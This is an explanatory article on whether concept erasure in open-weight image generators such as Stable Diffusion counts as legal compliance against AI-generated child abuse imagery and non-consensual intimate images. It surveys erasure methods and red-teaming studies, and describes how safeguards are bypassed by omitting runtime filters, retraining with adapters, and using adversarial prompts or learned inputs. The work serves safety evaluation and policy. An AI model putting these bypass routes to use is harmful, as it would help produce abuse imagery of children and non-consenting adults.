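# Should erasing content from a model's weights count as legal compliance for open image generators?

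## Open image generators, abuse imagery and what compliance means

An open image generator is an AI model that turns written descriptions into pictures and that anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. Designers, artists and researchers use these models every day, but other people use them to make sexual images of children or of real adults who never consented. One way developers make this harder is concept erasure, which changes a finished model so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or a named person's face. Lawmakers in the European Union, Britain and the United States have begun to place legal duties on the people who build, distribute and use these tools. Whether erasure satisfies such a duty depends partly on how the models work and partly on what the law requires.

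### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion and most of its rivals are diffusion models. To train one, a developer gathers a very large collection of captioned images, adds random noise to them, and adjusts the model's weights until it can estimate the noise well. These weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. The ability to depict nudity or a particular face is spread across a great many weights, so a developer cannot remove it as simply as deleting a file.

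To make a picture, the program uses the same skill in reverse, starting from pure noise that looks like static on an old television. It splits the user's description, the prompt, into small pieces called tokens and converts them into numbers that steer the model. At each step, the model estimates which part of the current image is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes some of that noise. After many steps, a clear picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, even with the same prompt, so a tester can usually report only how often a model produced something over many attempts, not that it always or never does.

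Diffusion models can also combine things that never appeared together in training. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, warn that a model trained on harmless pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to merge the two. A developer could therefore keep every abuse image out of the training data and still release a model that can produce new ones. Some developers did not keep abuse material out. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images from LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion captioned images, before its maintainers removed links to abuse material that researchers had found in it.

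Fine-tuning changes a finished model by training it again on a smaller set of images, so that it picks up a style, an object or a person. Full fine-tuning may rewrite all the weights and takes considerable computing power. Training an adapter takes less. The most common kind of adapter, the LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights as they are and adds a small set of new ones, which the user saves as a separate file and loads alongside the model. Most adapters are harmless, but the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and has it taken down, blames LoRAs for much of the spread of generated abuse material. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), people can train LoRAs on ordinary home computers, and the files are small enough to copy and share easily. In December 2025, IWF analysts counted 202 models on offer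 on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The earliest way for a developer to intervene is data filtering, which leaves unwanted images out of the training data so that the model never learns from them. Adobe trained its Firefly generator on licensed and public-domain pictures, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used an automatic detector to screen sexual content out of the LAION-5B dataset. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023) describes both cases and notes that the detector's biases carried over into the model.

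Filtering the training data also has limits. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested removing all pictures of children. Trying to produce abuse imagery would have been unlawful and unethical, so the study used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Automatic filters miss some images, and even when only a small percentage of the child images remained, producing the target picture took only a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on pictures of children reduced that difference further. The study concluded that current filters of this kind give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones, while making the model worse at depicting children for legitimate purposes. The stand-in limits the result because a child in glasses is a much more ordinary picture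 than the ones the filter is meant to prevent. But the experiment is directly relevant to what a determined user can add back to a model after downloading it.

Developers can also alter the weights of a model that has already learned the unwanted content. This is called concept erasure, and it costs far less than retraining from scratch on cleaner data.

A runtime filter is separate software that checks the prompt, the finished image or both while the model is in use, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. OpenAI put several layers of such checks around its DALL·E 3 generator. This can work reasonably well on a company's own servers, because the customer sends a prompt and receives a picture but has no access to the filter software. With an open-weight model, the filter is code on the user's own computer, stored alongside the weights. The model runs without it, so the user can leave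 it out. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe the necessary code changes as minor. Once the model is on a private machine, nobody else can tell that the filter has been removed.

Distribution is the remaining point of control. A developer can offer a model only through its own website, and a site that hosts other people's models can refuse or remove those built for abuse. Neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded.

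This is why researchers have put so much work into erasure. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual argument for it, which is that retraining on clean data is prohibitively expensive and a runtime filter leaves the model's own abilities untouched. Erasure builds the safeguard into the weights, so there is no separate component to leave out. But users have the weights too, and anyone who can fine-tune a model to add a new face can try to train an erased ability back in. Ó Ciardha and colleagues count careful curation of the training data among the harder safeguards to get around, but say that further training can undo even that. The dispute over erasure is therefore mostly about how much skill, time and money it adds to the task of misusing a model, and how many would-be abusers that stops.

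### NCII, CSAM and the scale of the problem

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or generated intimate images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. A nude picture of an invented adult becomes NCII if someone puts a colleague's face on it without the colleague's consent.

Whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) does not depend on consent, because a child cannot give it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues define AI-generated CSAM as any sexually explicit visual depiction of a child that someone creates or edits with AI tools. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that British law treats a generated image as a photograph if the two are indistinguishable, and bans cartoon-like images separately. At the time of publication, some EU member states still had no law against generated material. An image can be both CSAM and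 NCII, such as a "nudified" photograph of a schoolgirl, in which software has replaced her clothes with a generated body.

Removing nudity from a model helps address both kinds of image, but it also removes lawful nudes. Removing a named person protects only that person, and no developer can list in advance every private individual users might target.

The newest figures for AI-generated CSAM cover the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts confirmed 6,310 still images as illegal in those six months, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. Video has grown faster: the IWF counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. It also counted 4,586 AI-generated still images in 2025, for a total of 8,029 items that year. Those stills were only about 1% of all the abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025.

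Reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, another pair of numbers that appears often in political debate. Both figures cover only January to October, according to the notes to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Each report is a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds. Over the same ten months, the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. For full years, The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 193 reports in 2024 and 491 in 2025. The full-year figure for 2024 is lower than the ten-month one, presumably because it includes only reports with realistic imagery.

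American figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the national tipline, where technology companies report suspected abuse. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. An earlier version of the page put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, but 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Of the remaining reports, about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and more than 145,000 concern users who applied AI tools to an existing abuse file. NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played in half of the remaining reports. A firmer figure is the more than 158,000 images and videos that NCMEC staff classed as AI-generated over the three years to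 December 2025.

There is less data on NCII. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports from children who believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of those fakes may come from ordinary photo editing. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks shared thousands of sexual deepfakes from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. According to the IWF, 92% of the victims were teenagers or people in their twenties.

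None of these totals shows how much of the imagery came from open-weight models, which is the figure a regulator would most like to have. Companies report what happens on their own servers, so images made at home with a downloaded model go unreported unless they surface somewhere. The available evidence comes from monitoring what offenders tell each other. The IWF calls open models offenders' tool of choice, and its analysts have seen dark-web forums ban members for using commercial online generators because the companies could trace them. This is good evidence about committed offenders who use such forums, but we can infer little from it about teenagers who use nudifying apps, since they probably neither know nor care which model the app runs on.

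### Who may owe a duty

Several people or companies are usually involved between training a model and making an abusive image with it, and each controls different safeguards.

| Party | Role | Safeguards within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains or alters a model and releases it | Training data, weights, an optional filter, the decision to publish |
| Host | Stores and distributes models that others upload | Refusing, restricting or removing a model |
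| Operator of a service | Runs a model for customers through a website or app | Runtime filters, customer accounts, records of use |
| User | Writes the prompts and sometimes fine-tunes the model | Their own conduct |

These roles can overlap and change. A company that trains a model and also sells access to it is both developer and operator. A hobbyist who trains an adapter and uploads it becomes a small-scale developer. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for anyone who develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The operator of a nudifying app may have trained nothing, and may have chosen an open model because its filter was easy to leave out.

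Erasure requires changing a model's weights, so in practice it is the developer's safeguard. A host can require it before listing a model. An operator benefits from it but has better tools of its own, because its customers cannot access the weights. A user who deliberately makes an illegal image cannot argue in defence that the model was supposed to refuse.

### What "counts as compliance" can mean

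Suppose a developer removes a model's ability to generate nudity and publishes the weights. A year later, a man downloads a copy, adds an adapter that restores that ability, and makes nude pictures of a woman he works with. She complains to a regulator about the developer. Whether the erasure counts as compliance depends on how the law defines the developer's duty.

Erasure might fully satisfy a developer's legal duty, under what lawyers call a safe harbour. If the regulator found that the developer had erased the content by an accepted method, the case against the developer would end there. Developers would know before release where they stood, which matters to small teams and volunteers without legal departments. But they would have no legal reason to do more, even after researchers had shown how to reverse the accepted method.

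Erasure could instead be one factor in judging whether the developer took reasonable care. The regulator would then have to assess how well it worked. One measure is the residual rate, the share of test attempts in which the model still produces the erased content. The regulator could also consider whether the developer fine-tuned the model before release to see how quickly the content came back, and what else the developer could have afforded to do. This approach fits the facts of each case more closely, but it requires technical judgement that many regulators lack, and a developer may not learn whether it complied until long after releasing the model.

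Erasure might also have no bearing on the duty. Sometimes the duty concerns something else, such as a platform's obligation to take down an intimate image within a set time after a complaint, whatever model produced it. In other cases, only the result matters. If a rule forbids releasing a model that can produce certain images, the developer gets no credit for trying to remove them, and erasure helps only to the extent that the model can no longer produce them.

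## How nudity is erased from Stable Diffusion

Researchers who develop concept erasure usually test it by removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, two early releases of the model. They choose nudity because software can count nude images automatically and because, unlike abuse material, these images are lawful for researchers to generate. A developer worried about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) would probably also try removing nudity first.

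### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), whose approach later methods followed. The developer supplies only a short text label for what to remove, in this case the word "nudity", and no pictures. Everything else the method needs comes from what the model has already learned.

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder for the prompt, a large network called the U-Net that estimates the noise, and a decoder that turns the result into a full-size picture. ESD changes only the U-Net. The developer starts with two identical copies of it, keeps one frozen as a reference, and edits the other.

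At each training step, the edited copy starts from random noise and partly denoises it with the prompt "nudity", which leaves a half-finished image. The frozen original then estimates the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The training program combines the two estimates into a target:

target = ε₀(x, t) − η [ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t)]

Here x is the half-finished image, t is the current denoising step, which gives the network the expected noise level, and c is the prompt "nudity". The frozen original model's noise estimate is ε₀(x, c, t) with the prompt and ε₀(x, t) without it. The developer chooses η (eta), which sets the strength of the erasure. The program then adjusts the edited copy's weights slightly so that its estimate with the prompt, ε(x, c, t), moves closer to the target.

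The part in square brackets is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the noise estimate. Stable Diffusion normally adds a multiple of this kind of difference to make a picture follow its prompt. ESD instead subtracts the difference, and trains the weights so that the model predicts the result.

A noise estimate is a long list of numbers covering every part of the image. This example uses invented values for two of them. For a patch of skin, the frozen original estimates 0.30 without the prompt and 0.50 with it. The difference is 0.20, so with η = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Before training, the edited copy is identical to the original and also estimates 0.50. That is 0.40 too high, so training lowers it. For a patch of wall behind the figure, the original estimates 0.20 with or without the prompt, so the target is 0.20 and the edited copy already matches it. With η = 3, the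 target for the skin falls to 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, while the target for the wall remains 0.20. The same weights produce both estimates, so a change that corrects the skin estimate can move the wall estimate away from its target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 small updates. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data, by comparison, took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

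They also had to choose which weights to edit. The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture. Editing only those layers ties the erasure to particular words, which suits an artist's name. But nudity often appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it, so they left the cross-attention layers unchanged and edited the rest of the U-Net, which shapes every picture whatever the prompt. They called this version ESD-u.

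The test ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark called I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) through each model and passed the pictures to NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the edited model produced 134, or 83% fewer. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417.

Raising η removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects, measured by how accurately a classifier recognised them. At η = 1, accuracy fell by 7%. At η = 3, the method removed 88% of the nudity and accuracy fell by 14%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and accuracy fell by 34%. Going from η = 1 to η = 10 increased the nudity removed by nine percentage points and made the drop in accuracy almost five times as large.

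Image quality followed a similar pattern. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores are better. At η = 1 the score improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68, perhaps because the comparison photographs contain no nudity. At η = 3 it worsened to 17.27.

Erasure produces an ordinary file of weights. Bau Lab's project page, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, offers a nudity-erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for anyone to download. Gandikota and colleagues argued that their method made weights safe to distribute because even a user who had them could not get around the erasure. Later tests of erased models contradict that claim, but the claim explains why erasure looked promising for open-weight models in 2023.

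### Unified Concept Editing

Later the same year, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a single calculation. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the cross-attention layers. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning. Each cross-attention layer multiplies that vector by each of two grids of weights, producing a key, which determines which parts of the picture the token applies to, and a value, which determines what the token contributes there.

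UCE looks for new weights that turn the vector for "nudity" into the keys and values that an empty prompt used to give. The word still enters the model, but it has no more effect than if the user had typed nothing. The developer also lists concepts to preserve, and for those the new weights should give the same results as the old ones. Both demands fit into one expression, which UCE makes as small as possible:

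Σ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ c₀‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

W₀ is the original grid of weights and W the new one. The vectors cᵢ belong to the concepts to erase, c₀ to the empty prompt, and cⱼ to the concepts to preserve. The first sum measures how far the erased concepts still are from the empty prompt, and the second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved. Finding the best W is the same kind of problem as fitting a straight line to points, so a formula gives the answer directly (a "closed-form" solution). The whole edit takes less than a minute and generates no pictures, whereas ESD has to produce half-finished images of the concept it is erasing. For CSAM that difference could matter a great deal, because producing the training images might itself be a crime.

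A toy example shows how the edit works and how it can go wrong. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the original weights for one value are (2, 1). The vector for "nudity" is (1, 0), which gives a value of 2, and the empty prompt gives 0. The developer wants to preserve "tree", whose vector (0, 1) gives a value of 1. With new weights of (0, 1), "nudity" gives 0, matching the empty prompt, and "tree" still gives 1. But the developer didn't list "swimsuit", whose vector is (0.6, 0.8), as a concept to preserve. Its value drops from 2.0 to 0.8 because its vector points partly in the same direction as the one for "nudity".

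In the same test on the I2P prompts, UCE cut nudity by 49% and ESD-u by 64%. One would expect such a gap from an edit that changes only the layers that take in the prompt. But UCE's pictures stayed closer to the original model's, scoring 0.12 on LPIPS against 0.23 for ESD-u. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, starting at zero and rising with the difference.

UCE could also erase many things at once, but only to a limit. Removing 100 artists left FID at 15.09, close to the original 14.49, but removing 500 raised it to 72.40, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

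### The methods that followed

ESD and UCE are now mainly baselines for newer methods, most of which fall into four loosely defined families.

Training-based methods follow ESD and adjust the weights over many small steps, while closed-form methods follow UCE and calculate the new weights directly. MACE (2024) combined the two approaches by training a separate LoRA for each unwanted concept, then using a formula to merge up to 100 of them into the model. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE requires a lot of compute as a result and does not work on autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

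Adversarially trained methods, such as AdvUnlearn (2024) and STEREO (2025), were developed because researchers found that unusual inputs could bring erased content back. STEREO, for example, alternates between searching for such inputs and erasing the content again. The fourth family looks for the parts of the network that respond to the concept. ConceptPrune (2024) switches off individual neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Newer methods therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that separates a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

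*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026) presents CASE, a strong closed-form method that addresses a weakness in UCE. A word's vector is fixed, but its effect on the picture changes across steps and layers. CASE therefore runs the model briefly on 50 prompts associated with nudity and records each cross-attention layer's outputs. It then finds the main directions in which those outputs vary and removes them from the layer's weights.

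Moon and colleagues compared CASE with older methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 10,000 prompts meant to produce nudity and NudeNet as the judge.

| Method | Family | Images with nudity | Nearby content kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 37.7% | 0.609 | 13.20 |
| ESD | Training | 15.2% | 0.124 | 15.73 |
| Receler | Training | 14.9% | 0.327 | 15.88 |
| MACE | Training and closed form | 6.0% | 0.133 | 22.15 |
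| UCE | Closed form | 19.6% | 0.571 | 13.95 |
| CURE | Closed form | 26.3% | 0.574 | 13.78 |
| CASE | Closed form | 1.6% | 0.402 | 14.32 |

The "nearby content" column shows how reliably the model still depicts things whose descriptions lie close to "nudity". CASE leaves far less nudity than the other methods and hardly changes general image quality, but it loses about a third of that nearby content. One likely reason is that Moon and colleagues gave it no list of concepts to preserve when erasing nudity, because they could not find natural neighbours for it, as Monet is for Van Gogh.

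Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, return to training but define what to erase with pictures instead of a text label. They took 109 nude pictures and used an image editor to add clothing to each one, keeping the person, pose and scene the same. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, both with and without a prompt, to denoise a noisy version of each nude picture towards the clothed one. A second training goal keeps the model's behaviour on the clothed pictures unchanged. They report that seven kinds of attempt to recover the nudity each succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, and that general image quality stayed largely intact. They judged the pictures with a program other than NudeNet, which they found often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures as nude.

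*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptAcp, a method based on sparse features. It finds the one cross-attention block that responds most to the concept, works out what that block would have produced without the relevant features, and trains the block to produce that instead. On SDXL-Turbo, a later and faster model, it beat the best earlier method by an average of 36 percentage points across four test concepts, and its developers report that image quality held up.

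In their account of who might misuse a model, Xiahou and colleagues also explicitly assume that the provider bears no responsibility for what happens after someone else modifies the released weights. Most such papers leave this assumption unstated. It is a reasonable way to limit a technical study, but a regulator who adopted it would be presupposing an answer to the question in dispute.

Some methods that researchers call erasure leave the model's weights unchanged. GRACE, from Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), adds small adapters to the original model and adjusts their strength as each image is generated. Compared with the average of five other methods, its reported score for reducing sexual content was about 18% higher and its FID (lower is better) was 52% lower. But a user who leaves out the adapters presumably gets the original model back, so for an open-weight release, GRACE is more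 like a runtime filter than like ESD.

### The cost to other content

Erasing one concept also slightly weakens many others. *Erasing More Than Intended?* tested more than 100 concepts and found that erasure also affected concepts that look similar to the target or are related to it in meaning. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation of why this happens with closed-form methods. In a small experiment, they halved the cross-attention weights and found that the model could still draw a cat well. When they rotated each neuron's weights separately, which changed the angles between neurons, image quality collapsed. UCE and similar methods add a correction to the weights without regard to those angles. Sun and colleagues propose rotating a whole layer at once instead, which preserves the angles.

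*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on erasing nudity. It tests versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had removed nudity, using harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". A model that draws bananas and dogs well can still fail this prompt by leaving out the dog or making it green. The tests cover colours, counting, positions and pairs of objects. The paper measures the erasure itself with the 200 I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity.

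| Method | Nudity removed | Two objects correct | Number of objects correct | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 18.04 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 17.96 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 18.34 |
| ADV (adversarially trained) | 100% | 19.9% | 25.9% | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 73.11 |

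ESD's FID barely changes, so a developer who published only that score could truthfully report no loss of quality, even though the model's success with two objects falls by almost a third. In the most extreme case, EraseDiff removes all the nudity because the model has stopped drawing much of anything. A rule based only on the residual rate would still rank it joint first.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between removing nudity and keeping these skills, but in their own figures ACE removed 99.5% of the nudity and still did about as well as the original model on pairs of objects and on counting. ACE did worse on other tests. When the researchers made the nudity prompts innocent, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's pictures matched the new prompts 15% less well than the original model's did. On a second benchmark, its score for placing objects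 to the left or right of each other fell by 31%. Still, the damage varies so much between methods that a developer cannot blame all of it on erasure itself. The original model was also weak, failing almost two-thirds of the two-object prompts, and newer models may lose more or less than this one did.

ESD's success rate also varies widely between tests. It removed 83% of the nudity in its developers' own test, 64% in the UCE paper, about 60% in the comparison by Moon and colleagues and 93% here. Most of these tests use different prompts and ways of counting. A regulator can therefore learn little from the share of nudity that remains unless everyone has to use the same test.

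### Why consent cannot be erased

All of these methods need a description of what to remove, which is always something visible. ESD and UCE use a word. CASE uses prompts and the activity they cause inside the model. VisualErase uses pairs of pictures of the same person, so it teaches the model to put clothes on people regardless of who they are or what they have agreed to.

Consent is not visible in a picture, so no amount of training can teach a model to block only the nude images made without it. Suppose a woman uses Stable Diffusion to make a nude picture of herself, and a colleague makes the same picture without asking her. If both use the same adapter, prompt and starting noise, the model produces the same image. Only the colleague's picture is NCII, but any change to the weights that prevented it would prevent hers too. Consent can also be partial or temporary. The woman might agree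 to a picture for her partner but not to its publication, or change her mind a year later, and the weights people had already downloaded would stay the same.

Identity is only a little easier to erase. A model can link a famous name to a face because its training data contained many captioned pictures of that person, and a developer can weaken the link. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, which used three celebrities, a detector recognised the celebrity in 68.5% of the original model's pictures, in 10.2% after CASE and in 0.2% after UCE. But UCE also cut the detection rate for other celebrities from 62% to 47%. All these faces depend on the same ability to draw a person, and Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, found that as they erased more celebrities, Stable Diffusion became visibly worse at drawing people in general.

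For someone who is not famous, there may be nothing to erase, because the model has probably never linked her name to her face. The user supplies her likeness by training an adapter on her photographs or by editing one of them directly. The model also cannot be used to distinguish a real person's face from an invented one, which may happen to resemble somebody. Even the celebrity tests depend on a detector that already has a list of famous faces.

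A developer can erase only a proxy for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), such as nudity. Removing all nudity would prevent most NCII for as long as the erasure lasted, but it would also remove lawful nudes. Removing only photographic nudity would spare paintings and cartoons, but it would still treat consenting adults and victims alike. Operators and hosts can take consent into account because they deal with people. An operator can ask for proof that the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed, and a host can act on a complaint from someone whose likeness an adapter reproduces.

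The definition of CSAM, by contrast, does not depend on consent. Most of what makes it illegal is visible in the image, so a developer can at least describe what the model should no longer produce.

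## What tests of erased models found

Developers of an erasure method usually test it by entering prompts and counting how often the unwanted content appears. That is a fair test for a model on a company's website, where customers can enter little besides prompts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also give the model other kinds of input, use its internal numbers to search for weak points, and train it further. Since 2024, several research groups have tested erased models in these ways. Most of the groups erased everyday objects, art styles or famous faces, so their results are only indirect evidence about intimate imagery.

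### Suppression and removal

A model that no longer draws churches may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may only have stopped connecting the word "church" with them. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. After avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the picture towards a church, but the model can still draw one if something else does. After removal, the prompt still steers towards churches, but the model is so unlikely to draw one that it produces something similar instead. People with the weights can steer a model in many ways besides typing a word, so avoidance gives much weaker protection once a model is public.

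Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated more than 100,000 images. Classifiers checked each image for the erased content. The table gives average rates from the May 2025 preprint. An adversarial prompt is one that a program has optimised to get past the erasure. A learned input is a set of numbers, used in place of a word, that a program searches for using the model's weights. In the "unfinished picture" test, the original model began each image and the erased model completed it.

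| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned input | Unfinished picture | Unrelated content still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (cross-attention only) | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
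| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look close to perfect with ordinary prompts, but a learned input raises UCE's rate from 4% to 71%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to get worse at the chosen content, resists learned inputs best but does the most damage to the model's other output. STEREO does almost as much damage.

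A method can also pass one test and fail another. RECE resisted adversarial prompts fairly well, but the erased content came back in 58% of attempts with a learned input. Task Vector resisted learned inputs, but when Lu and colleagues blanked out part of a Van Gogh painting, the erased model filled the gap with a recognisable version of the missing part. This test is better evidence of what the weights still contain than of practical danger, because anyone who has the original model doesn't need the erased one.

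Another test changed only how the program generated each picture, with no search and no retraining. Erased content appeared in 31% of cases for ESD-x, 28% for ESD-u and 22% for UCE. These figures are based on the best of several pictures, so they overstate the chance of success on a single attempt, but a user at home can also make several pictures and keep the best. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, though they add that some methods do not fit clearly into either category.

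### Inputs other than text

Many people use image generators to edit photographs or to reproduce a subject from example pictures, and both involve inputs other than words. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasure still works with such inputs. They erased ten everyday things, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, an adversarially trained method. The basic test used 150 images of each thing, and a detection program then looked for the erased object.

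The researchers ran each non-text test twice. In one version, they prepared the input using the erased model's own weights. In the other, they used only the original Stable Diffusion, as an outsider might do when attacking a model on a company's server.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned from examples, without the erased weights | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
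| Learned from examples, with the erased weights | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Derived from an existing picture, without the erased weights | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Derived from an existing picture, with the erased weights | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The original model produced the object in 96% of attempts with ordinary prompts. When attackers had access to the erased weights, the rates for models erased with ESD and UCE rose most of the way back to that level, and even the rate for Receler almost quadrupled. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has such access, though Weng and colleagues describe it as rarely realistic, which may be true of commercial services.

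The last two rows need more caution because the starting picture in those tests already contained the erased object, so the model was partly reproducing something the user had supplied. A person who wants to "nudify" a photograph starts with a clothed picture, and the model has to invent what the clothes cover. The tests show that erasure does little to stop a model from copying, but a rate above 90% cannot be extrapolated to that kind of editing.

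Weng and colleagues also built a defence, IRECE, which finds the part of the picture where the erased object is forming and replaces it with noise. In the hardest test, it reduced the rates to 35% for ESD, 54% for UCE and 42% for Receler. But IRECE does not change the weights, so the user of a downloaded model could omit it, as they could a runtime filter.

### More specific prompts

Ordinary language can also get around erasure. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, whose 5,056 prompts describe 79 common objects in different sizes, colours and materials. They tested six erasure methods (UCE, RECE, MACE, SPM, ESD and AdvUnlearn) on three versions of Stable Diffusion, generating four images per prompt, or 20,224 per model.

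The unedited model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure, the object still appeared in roughly 23% to 35% of images, with RECE and AdvUnlearn at the lower end and SPM at the upper end. In many failures, the model no longer drew an object when the prompt gave only its name, but still drew it when the prompt added a detail. One erased model drew a bird when prompted for a "red bird" but not when prompted for a "bird".

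Broad categories were harder to erase. When Saha and colleagues erased a whole category such as "vehicle", members of that category, such as cars, still appeared more than 80% of the time in six of the categories. Erasing the members one after another worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the category name. A developer who erases a single broad word may therefore leave the model able to generate much of what that word covers. However, the benchmark doesn't include people, so these results may not apply to erasing "nudity".

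Other content suffered too. For objects that the researchers wanted to keep, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%.

### Sexual, violent and frightening images

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest comparison on sexual content in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They tested 13 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, covering nudity, violence and horror. Their main test used 5,637 prompts to produce 8,015 images per method. Three people labelled the original model's images, and the researchers chose the detection program that agreed well with those labels.

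Four of the 13 methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the model away from unwanted content as it generates a picture. They include the most effective of the 13, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which removed 92% of the unsafe images. Chen and colleagues consider such methods unsuitable for open models because users can bypass them.

The nine methods that change the model did worse. AdvUnlearn removed 71% of the unsafe images, SalUn 64%, MACE 34% and UCE 26%. The two versions of ESD removed only 5% and 8%, and on prompts from 4chan they produced slightly more unsafe images than the original model.

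ESD-u did far better in the earlier tests on nudity, but Chen and colleagues' test was much harder. They used each method to erase all three themes at once and counted violence and horror as well as nudity. They also suggest that ESD depends heavily on settings tuned to each concept. A good result on one kind of content is therefore weak evidence about a model whose developer has tried to erase several kinds.

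They then erased nudity, violence and horror separately and tried adversarial prompts made without access to the erased weights. For nudity, they used 150 prompts with ten images each.

| Method | Nude images removed, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 92.1% |
| MACE | 91.9% |
| SalUn | 73.7% |
| UCE | 49.5% |
| ESD-u | 44.3% |
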